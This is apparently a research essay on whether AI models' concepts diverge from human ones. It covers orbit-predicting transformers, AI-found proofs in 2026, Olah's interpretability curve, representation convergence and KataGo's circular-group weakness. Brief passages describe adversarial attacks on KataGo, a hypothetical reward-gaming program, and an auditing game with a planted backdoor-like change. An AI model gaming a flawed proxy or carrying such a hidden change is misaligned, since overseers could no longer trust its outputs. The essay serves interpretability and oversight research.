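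However, the networks didn't keep this quantity constant when they predicted many steps ahead without new video. When Bao corrected the drift, prediction errors fell by about 3 percent in all three networks. Random corrections usually increased the errors, though in one network some of them reduced errors more than Bao's correction did. These networks seem to share a human concept but follow it imperfectly, like the chess network that found a winning move in its middle layers and then played another.

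In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the binned coordinates and tried other ways to add physical structure. They trained some transformers to predict both a planet's position and its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This cut the forecasts' average squared error from 1.08 to 0.14 in the original three training runs.

Learning the force remained difficult. The best version measured each planet's position relative to its star and learned how its own representation of the planet should change from one moment to the next. Christou and colleagues then gave it 25 examples of the force on each orbit and tested whether it predicted the force's direction correctly at other points. Its average score was 0.544, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.337 for the plain transformer. A constant error of 57 degrees would also give a score of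 0.544. The result comes from a single pretraining run.

The original orbit transformer is best classed as using a different method, since it predicts where planets go, apparently without calculating the force that moves them. Liu and colleagues could describe what their retrained transformers represent because they knew to look for forces and ellipses. Vafa and colleagues could rule out Newton's description for the original transformer, but could say only that it seems to rely on a collection of rules of thumb. Nobody has yet written those rules down, even though the network is far from superhuman and physicists have understood planetary orbits for more than 300 years.

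## Proofs and discoveries by general-purpose models in 2026

Unlike the orbit network, the strongest general-purpose models of 2026 write out their arguments in full. Some of those arguments settle problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. These models don't outperform people across all of mathematics, let alone most intellectual work, but no earlier system has come closer to general superhuman capability.

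The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), these were under 10 percent of the problems the AI had tried. A month earlier, OpenAI had solved a famous problem about fluids. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster calling this "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion.

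A chess program shows only its moves, so the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero had to work out the reasons themselves. A proof includes its reasoning, so for each result we can ask whether people could follow it, how long that took, and whether the ideas were new.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

Many of the 2026 proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can now be certain that a theorem is true before any of them understands why.

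People have had a similar experience with each other's proofs. *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes an early manuscript by Johan Håstad that Fortnow read as a graduate student in 1985. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step, but couldn't explain the intuition when an advisor asked for it. The intuition came only years later, when Fortnow and a colleague wrote a different proof. So a proof that baffles its first readers may just be new or badly written, and we need to look at what happens once people work on it.

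### The strange code in the Unique Games proof

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In a *unique game*, each constraint connects two variables, and the value of one determines the value the other must have. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where nearly all the constraints can be satisfied together from games where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

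Proofs in this area often use a *code*, a redundant way of writing down a choice so that a checker can catch errors by reading only a few symbols. The *long code* records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the choice. With three options there are eight questions, such as "Is it the first or the third?" A noise test checks whether the answers to nearly identical questions agree.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, started reading OpenAI's version on the night of its release. Her husband published her text messages in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She called the proof "alien craziness" and wrote that it uses "a completely new bizarre code", built recursively, which is neither the long code nor its known alternative, the short code.

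This code is the best candidate for a new concept among the 2026 proofs. Moshkovitz knew the existing codes well and didn't recognize it. But she was giving a first impression, and several of her complaints were about the writing, which included irrelevant citations and used earlier results without explaining them. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component of the proof guaranteed, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper.

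She also expected people to learn a lot from such proofs, and thought there might be another proof using the half-space code, which she considers natural. If there is, the strange code would be one of several routes to the theorem. Human researchers were still making progress too, and three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard rumors of the AI proof in September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

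### Proofs that people quickly reworked

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once. Each condition involves three yes-or-no variables, as in "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". Trying every combination of *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

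OpenAI refuted this in late October. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm's running time is essentially

2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* approaches zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every *c*. But the fraction falls very slowly, and for a million variables it is still about 0.97, with logarithms in base 2. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

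Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted simpler proofs, giving up the best possible bound for clarity. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. In a statement on AI use, reproduced in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), they say that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore approaches.

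Experts have also understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns functions that take many bits and return a number between 0 and 1. A bit's *influence* measures how much the result tends to change when you flip that bit. The conjecture says that if such a function is a low-degree polynomial and isn't nearly constant, at least one bit must have substantial influence.

The conjecture matters because the chance that a quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential remaining bit until the function is nearly constant, then predict how the quantum algorithm would probably answer. For yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer therefore can't answer them with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

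The startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove that some bit always has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that four computer scientists had written an exposition of the proof within a few days of the announcement. They may have had longer than that to work on it, because the company had told Aaronson about the proof several weeks before announcing it. Aaronson also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years.

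In both cases, people could restate the AI's argument in their own terms within days or weeks. An idea beyond human understanding would have been much harder to simplify. But these may be unusually easy cases, since experts tend to write about the proofs they manage to follow. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of its proofs so far.

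### The main idea of the Riemann proof

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as chance would allow. If each whole number *x* above 1 had an independent probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to one million. There are 78,498, a difference of 129. Under the hypothesis, the difference up to *n* never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is one million.

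On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude for a problem about equations in finite number systems such as clock arithmetic. He describes it as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem.

Stepanov wanted to show that an equation has at most a certain number of solutions, *N*. The trick is to construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, so *N* can't exceed *D*. The bound improves if the polynomial has a *multiple* zero at each solution, as (*x* − 3)² has a double zero at 3. If every solution counts *m* times, then

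*N* × *m* ≤ *D*

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a single zero at each solution, there can be at most 1,000 solutions. Another polynomial with a tenfold zero at each solution lowers that maximum to 200, even though the higher multiplicity requires raising the degree to 2,000.

Mathematicians check that a zero is multiple by differentiating. For example, the derivative of (*x* − 3)² is 2(*x* − 3), which is also zero at 3. This check doesn't carry over to prime numbers, because a whole number has no variable to differentiate by, so Alpöge needed a substitute for multiplicity.

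The solution was a chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift is an established construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. In this proof, each lift acts like extra multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested using √*X* lifts, or 1,000 when *X* is one million. Alpöge expects that detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge had already found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and had identified the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me". Mathematicians already had both Stepanov's method and theta lifts, so the novelty seems to be using one in place of the other on such a scale. However, this is an early account by one of the proof's creators, who says he lacks expertise in some of the mathematics and is partly paraphrasing Claude's summary.

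### From 17 million lines to a readable argument

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code within a day, and several independent programs had confirmed that it proves the right statement.

Understanding it is taking longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, keeps a record of the attempts, including his own guide, which he wrote with three AI systems. The proof now exists in several forms:

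| Version | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | November 20 | about 17 million lines |
| Alpöge's generated text (not released) | by November 20 | over 250,000 pages |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | November 22 | 265 pages, unfinished |
| Shortened Lean code, readable edition | November 25 | about 300,000 lines |
| Shortened Lean code, compact edition | November 25 | about 76,000 lines |

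Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude produced the shortened versions. In five days they cut the code to less than a two-hundredth of its original length, so most of that length had nothing to do with the difficulty of the ideas. The edition they made for reading is about four times as long as the compact one, so length is a poor guide to readability.

Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some simpler estimates. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in classical terms, but it doesn't prove any of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those. If the proof contains an idea that number theorists will struggle with, it's probably in the proofs of those statements.

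In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Alpöge thinks much shorter arguments will follow fairly quickly, and developments in the first five days support his prediction about length.

Human proofs of this size are hard to digest too. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. An expert had been reading it for months before it appeared online on November 20. Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Those models could evidently follow a long human argument well enough to help find problems in it.

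### How new the ideas are

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results by how well people have digested them, with the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis last. The other two show that the equations for a moving fluid can *blow up*, meaning that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. One of these proofs is already human-readable. The other still needs to be written up properly, but it uses a strategy that experts expected to work, which is to compute an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one exists nearby.

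An earlier blowup result also extended a human approach, which Tao (2026) credits in a September social media post to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The approach starts with a flow and adds a small, localized ripple. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, and then the process repeats with a finer ripple. The previous version needed an outside force that wasn't perfectly smooth, and the new one removed that limitation. The proof contained a lot of AI work, which Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks rewriting into an acceptable form.

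Sometimes the AI succeeded by ignoring something people believed. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematical object that Alpöge found with AI, which an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. They may have missed the object because they trusted the paper, not because they lacked a concept needed to describe it.

New objects can also be easy to understand. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, was impressed by "a simple, easy-to-describe non-sofic group" among OpenAI's summer results. (Mathematicians can approximate a sofic group by shuffling finite lists, and had long wondered whether every group is sofic.)

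People have also reused an AI's idea. Earlier in the year, GPT refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians then built a counterexample to a different conjecture. Aaronson writes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that they did almost all the work themselves but took direct inspiration from GPT's refutation. This is better evidence of learning than the grandmasters' puzzle scores, because the mathematicians applied the idea to a new problem and produced a result others could check.

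In the summer, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Astra wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. He said this before the October and November proofs, but nearly all of those also answer questions that people had asked. If a model had its own mathematical concepts, they might be easier to see in questions it chose itself.

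Models from different companies have also proved the same theorems. Computational Complexity notes that Anthropic published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shortly after OpenAI's. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on November 23 both companies proved that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the *permanent*, a relative of the determinant. Anthropic's lower bound on the circuit's size is exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) and OpenAI's is exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)), so their arguments must differ at least in detail.

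The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict that separate models find the same truths, but these models' agreement is weaker evidence of natural concepts than AlphaZero's discovery of human piece values. A true theorem is the same for everyone, and these models learned from the same mathematical literature, whereas AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

### What a readable proof reveals about the model

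A proof has to be written in a language that lets others check it. Alpöge's Lean library directly depends only on Mathlib, a shared collection of mathematical definitions and theorems. Every new term in the proof must reduce to definitions that mathematicians have already accepted. If Claude used an untranslatable concept to find the argument, that concept couldn't appear in the finished proof.

Human mathematicians also leave out much of how they found a result. Someone might discover a theorem by picturing a shape and then publish only algebra, and a reader could understand every line without suspecting there was a picture.

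The models' output is even harder to interpret because they learned mathematics largely from human writing. They would tend to use human terms in a proof regardless of how they worked internally. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described its addition as the method taught in school, but its activations showed a different method.

Even two written versions of the same proof can differ. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem is proved, but the computer checked a different argument from the one people read. Either version may also differ from the computation that produced them.

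The readable proofs show that these models can express superhuman results in concepts people share or can learn. That's useful for anyone who wants AI to explain its work, particularly in mathematics, where a computer can reject a false step. But a model could write good proofs and still represent the mathematics internally in an unfamiliar way.

To find out, researchers would have to look at the activations, but the published accounts of these proofs describe only text and code. Researchers could, for example, look for activations that represent the strange code from the Unique Games proof while a model works on related problems, then change those activations and see whether the model's next steps change accordingly.

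Mathematics is also useful for testing whether a model's concepts have different boundaries from human ones, because a definition settles even the rarest cases. Researchers could ask a model for quick judgments about thousands of odd but valid examples of a concept and compare its answers with the definition. A pattern of mistakes like KataGo's with circular groups would suggest that the model relies on something other than the definition it can recite. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the models behind most of these proofs, so for now only those companies could examine them.

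## Whether divergence waits for general superhuman capability

The strongest models of 2026 still fall short of general superhuman capability. If AI concepts diverged from human ones only beyond that point, no existing system should show a clear divergence, but several do:

| System | Skill compared with people | Kind of divergence | Where it shows | Can people learn or describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
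| Modular-addition networks | No better | Different method | Every sum | Yes, completely |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding | No better | Different method | Ordinary sums | Yes, in plain English |
| Orbit transformer | Far from superhuman | Different method | Ordinary orbits | Not so far |
| ESM-2 | No direct comparison | Possible new concepts | Natural proteins | Often, in existing terms |
| AlphaFold 3 and similar models | Better than physics-based software | Different method and boundary | Altered binding sites | The errors yes, the cause only partly |
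| AlphaZero | Superhuman at chess | Different weighting, possibly new concepts | Ordinary positions | Grandmasters probably learned some of it |
| KataGo | Superhuman at Go | Different boundary | Rare circular groups | Yes, even amateurs can |
| Models behind the 2026 proofs | Superhuman on some problems | One possible new concept | Written proofs | Mostly, for the proofs experts have studied |

KataGo and AlphaFold 3 are the strongest evidence against the claim that divergence waits for general superhuman capability. Each has a version of a familiar concept that works in ordinary cases and fails in unusual ones, so translating it with the ordinary human word would sometimes be wrong. The addition networks are weaker evidence, because researchers could translate the networks' methods without much trouble once they had found them.

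The narrower claim that AIs need general superhuman capability to form concepts people *can't learn* might still be true. No case in the table clearly contradicts it. But the table doesn't confirm it either, because nobody has named most of the patterns in AlphaZero's later layers or written down the orbit transformer's rules.

### The curve attributed to Chris Olah

The best-known argument for late divergence comes from Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, and used a curve to describe how easy models are to interpret as they become stronger:

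- Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret because each coefficient has a clear meaning.
- Somewhat stronger models are harder. They lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations.
- As models approach human-level performance, their concepts become clearer. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.
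- Beyond human level, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

Olah commented that the post described these views accurately. The last stage was a hypothesis, since the evidence came from image classifiers that had not reached it.

Hubinger's post doesn't specify what a system has to be human-level *at*. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero would be on the curve, Olah offered only "wild speculation", but thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack. Olah said the same of ordinary image classifiers, having learned from them about unexpected features that distinguish dog breeds. Olah also hoped people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort, and expected the downward slope to consist of useful ideas that take increasing effort to learn.

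Olah's answer doesn't support the claim that divergence requires general superhuman capability. A program can be past the peak in one game and unable to do anything else, and an ordinary classifier can already contain unfamiliar ideas. The grandmaster study fits this view fairly well, because the players seem to have learned something from AlphaZero after hours of work, though perhaps only a different weighting of familiar concepts.

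Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later and found the evidence for the curve weak. Researchers could say that a classifier's features looked close to human concepts, but they mostly didn't know how the network constructed those features. Filan also argued that a system can use simple concepts that are hard to recover. For example, neuroscientists can't read most of a person's everyday concepts from the wiring of the brain.

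Filan used Go as a test. Players had learned from the programs' moves, but Filan knew of nobody who had learned anything about Go by looking inside the programs. Filan also didn't know of anyone who had checked whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out satisfactorily. The theory would be a good test of a program's concepts because it gives exact answers even in positions that no player would reach.

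### What happened to image classifiers

Research on newer image classifiers can test both slopes of the curve. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine of them. For one unit of a network at a time, people saw some images that activated it strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then had to say which of two new images would activate it more, which should be easy if the unit represents a clear concept.

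More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. When shown natural images as examples, they were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. None of the models was easier to interpret than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest designs were harder to interpret.

The improvement from AlexNet to InceptionV1 therefore didn't continue, at least for single units. Larger networks might still have clearer concepts that involve many units, but this experiment would have missed them.

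*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) provides evidence about the downward slope. It compares classifiers with primate vision in three ways. Two measure how well a network's activations predict the activity of neurons in monkeys that see the same images. The third compares the parts of each picture that people marked as important for recognizing the object with the parts that most affected the network's decision.

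As classifiers became more accurate, all three measures first rose and then fell. In one comparison, the networks that best predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons scored about 70 percent on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. In another, 111 models matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, from 2023, predicted the neurons' activity only as well as a model from 2019.

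The results resemble Olah's curve, but the decline comes too early to fit the claim that divergence begins only with general superhuman capability. These networks only classify images, and so few of them outperformed people that the decline must have begun among those that did not.

Higher accuracy doesn't make the decline inevitable either. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked, the networks' decisions became more humanlike and their activations predicted the monkeys' neurons better. Some classifiers had diverged from people by giving more weight to familiar features, such as backgrounds and watermarks, that people also notice but consider less important for recognizing an object.

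Lomasov and colleagues also argue that AI systems become more alien as they get better at a task. But they compared layers within one chess network, so they can't show what happens when a whole network becomes more skilled.

### Whether better models converge

The opposite view is that concepts become more alike as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that differently trained networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It found that larger vision and language models match more closely in which inputs they represent as similar. If human concepts reflect the same reality, more capable AIs should have more humanlike concepts.

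But large models can look more alike than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that models with more activations per layer score higher by chance on *global* similarity measures, which compare all the inputs at once. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, 2,304 for two 48-layer models compared with 144 for two 12-layer models, so their best match tends to be higher by chance.

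To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that, for example, each image was paired with the wrong caption. They then calculated the models' similarity again to see how high it could get by chance. If *s* is the original score, *τ* is a threshold that few shuffled scores exceed, and 1 is the highest possible score, the corrected score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

or zero if *s* is below *τ*. With a threshold of 0.25, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the global trend toward convergence largely disappeared. Models still agreed substantially about which inputs were nearest to each other, but not about how far apart they were.

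Two models can easily agree on which concepts are closer to a given concept without agreeing on the distances themselves. For example, one model might place three animals at distances 1, 2 and 3 from "dog", while another places the same animals at 1, 4 and 9.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can also remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When they compared particular layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend stayed positive. They consider global convergence an open question.

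Even real convergence wouldn't guarantee that the models are right. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters had the most similar representations on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models had even higher similarity scores than trained ones (0.864 compared with 0.612), so much of the similarity may come from the models' design. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models could also converge on a concept that people lack.

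AlphaZero's discovery of human piece values remains good evidence that some concepts converge. But the most accurate image classifiers aren't the ones that most closely resemble primate vision, so greater skill doesn't generally bring AI concepts closer to human ones.

### Training instead of skill

Divergence might instead appear at any level of skill, and its form might depend on the training data, the objective and the architecture. A commenter on the forum post *Natural Categories Update* suggests a simple version of this view, in which training on human data pushes a network to divide the world as people do, a pressure absent in self-play programs such as DeepMind's MuZero. The commenter expects interpretation to become much harder just as AI passes human level, because there will be few examples that are both superhuman and understandable to people.

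The cases don't fit this neatly. AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, while Haiku learned from a great many human explanations of addition but adds by a different method.

A network's objective and the information available to it also seem to affect which concepts it learns. The Othello networks often learned little more about the board than which moves were legal, and an orbit transformer represented forces or ellipses depending on how many past positions it was given. Architecture mattered less than some people expected in Go, where a vision transformer had the same weakness as convolutional networks.

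The main problem with this view is that almost any result could fit it. A useful version has to predict which kinds of training will produce which divergences. Shi and colleagues tried to do this for two simple kinds of model. They proved that the training procedure or the objective determines the ways in which independently trained copies will be similar. Experiments on those models confirmed the main predictions, but several predictions failed for trained networks that didn't meet the proofs' assumptions.

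The four views do unevenly on the evidence:

| View | Evidence that fits | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence waits for general superhuman capability | Readable proofs from 2026 | KataGo, AlphaFold 3, image classifiers |
| Olah's curve, applied to each skill separately | AlphaZero's unnamed patterns, the later decline in image classifiers | No clearer units after InceptionV1, KataGo's weakness |
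| Concepts converge with skill | AlphaZero's piece values, similarity among models of materials | KataGo's weakness, the later decline in image classifiers |
| Training determines divergence | Orbit transformers, classifiers trained on human markings | Little, because the view rules out so little |

KataGo is a problem for Olah's curve, which predicts that AIs past human level will have crisp concepts that people would find useful if they could learn them. KataGo plays far better than any person, but its flawed concept of a safe group seems more like the confused approximations on the early part of the curve.

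A single system can apparently contain a mix of confused, human and alien concepts. A curve that gives each system one overall level of interpretability would hide this mix. Even a small share of confused or alien concepts could matter if an important decision depended on them.

### How far the evidence from games carries

Several of the clearest cases come from board games, which are simpler than the situations that alignment researchers worry about. A game program receives the board and the pieces as input, and these basic objects never change. The diamond-making machine in Arbital's example faces an *ontological crisis* when it discovers that the atoms in its goal are not basic objects. KataGo can't face such a crisis, because the stones in its game are not made of anything more basic.

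This weakens the evidence from games for agreement with human concepts more than the evidence for divergence. Shared pieces and rules may explain much of AlphaZero's agreement with people. But KataGo went wrong even though its input included the stones and the liberty counts, so fixed basic objects don't prevent divergence in the concepts built on them.

Games also have a programmed goal, so KataGo's concept of a safe group can be wrong without changing what counts as winning. When a circular group dies, KataGo loses the game and the error is visible. If a system instead learned a goal that depended on the faulty concept, the error could look like success. For example, a program trained to build as many safe groups as possible, as judged by its own network, could fill the board with circular groups that can be captured and still receive a perfect score.

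No game program in the table had a goal of this kind, so these cases can't show how often learned values would go wrong. They do show that a program can rely on a faulty concept while pursuing the correct goal.

The rules of a game also provide an objective way to settle disagreements. When KataGo and an amateur disagree about a ring, they can play on and see who captures it. No such procedure exists for disagreements about fairness or harm. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, who co-wrote the AlphaZero concept study, uses the example of two people with different cultures and vocabularies to show why aligning values is difficult. A misunderstanding between them might come from different words, different concepts or different values.

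One could argue that values will be harder to learn than Go concepts, since training couldn't fix KataGo even with perfect scoring, which isn't available for values. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about values, an advantage KataGo lacked. The game evidence can't show which difference matters more.

The methods for finding concepts are also limited because they favor ones that people already have or could easily learn. Pierucci and colleagues compare the result to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people haven't found extraterrestrial life in such a large universe. Networks could represent a vast range of things, but researchers keep finding familiar concepts, possibly because those are what they look for.

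Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If part of a network has ten activations that can each be on or off, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide those states into two groups, a number with 309 digits. People could never describe more than a tiny fraction of these divisions, but nearly all of them are arbitrary and would be useless to the network. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks use concepts that people can't describe.

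One proposal is to reverse the usual order of research. Researchers would first look for a pattern in the activations that recurs across many inputs, then change it to see whether the model's behavior changes, and only then ask what the pattern means. This could reveal concepts that a search based on human labels would miss, though a pattern without a name might just be one that researchers haven't understood yet.

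KataGo's weakness is a partial exception to the problem with methods, because researchers found it by training an opponent, without looking for any particular concept. The same approach could work outside games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, notes that image classifiers and language systems are also vulnerable to changes that look harmless. But an opponent can find only differences that affect behavior, and it needs some way to tell when the system has failed.

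### Leaving translation to AI assistants

AI assistants that translate the concepts of more advanced systems need to be able to investigate those systems and explain what they find, and people need to be able to catch their mistakes. The assistants don't need to think exactly like humans.

Hubinger offers an argument in favor. He thinks the decline at the end of Olah's curve may occur only because the curve assumes a human overseer. With an *amplified overseer*, such as a person working with AI help, interpretability might keep rising or level off. The 2026 proofs offer some support, since AI helped people shorten the Riemann proof and understand parts of the Unique Games proof.

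Many of the known divergences can also be described briefly in ordinary words, including Haiku's method of addition, KataGo's weakness and AlphaZero's readiness to give up material. Discovering them was the difficult part. AI assistants could run many more experiments than human researchers can, so they might find such divergences much faster, even if they couldn't explain a completely new concept.

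The strongest reason for caution is that assistants may share the errors they are supposed to detect. AlphaFold 3 and similar models made the same mistake about an altered binding site. Leela Zero misjudges circular groups much as KataGo does, so using it to check KataGo would only have made the wrong answer more convincing. If language models are most alike where their reasoning fails, agreement among assistants could be least reliable on the hardest questions.

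Assistants trained in a different way might help, but only if the difference affects the relevant concept. Changing the architecture didn't remove the Go weakness. A much weaker human amateur could correct KataGo because they had a reliable way to count liberties. A good translator of a strong system may therefore need independent methods more than greater skill.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a translation is safe. Dangerous circular groups hardly ever occur in normal games, but an attacker that aimed for them beat KataGo almost every time. Similarly, an assistant's translation of "harmful" could match people's judgment in nearly every ordinary case, but a system that searched for plans that count as harmless under that translation might mostly find ones that people would consider harmful.

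Assistants also may not know how they or other models work, as Haiku's wrong account of its own addition suggests. Pierucci and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a model reports everything relevant about one of its concepts, but the concept matches no human one. The model could still list what activates the concept, which other concepts are close to it, and what happens when somebody changes it. People might learn to use the concept from such examples without being able to define it, as the grandmasters may have done with some of AlphaZero's ideas.

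In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes an extreme scenario in which human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's ontology. No assistant could solve that problem by working harder. The known cases are far from this extreme, since people have translated at least part of almost every system they have studied closely.

A superhuman system could learn what people mean by their words, as language models already do to a large extent, and still use different concepts in its own decisions. The human simulator in the vault example predicts how people use a word without using the same concept to make its decisions.

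Early divergence therefore makes assistants less trustworthy, but it also lets researchers test them before anyone depends on them. Hubinger's post describes an *auditing game* that Olah's team used. One researcher secretly changes a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another has to work out what changed by examining the network's internals, without looking at the pictures it gets wrong.

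AI assistants could play the same game. A planted change may be easier to find than a concept that went wrong during ordinary training, so the assistants should also look for natural flaws in systems like KataGo. The circular-group weakness would no longer be a fair test, because an assistant could have read about it. Researchers would need to use an adversarial program to find a new weakness, keep it secret, and see whether the assistant could find and explain it by examining only the network.
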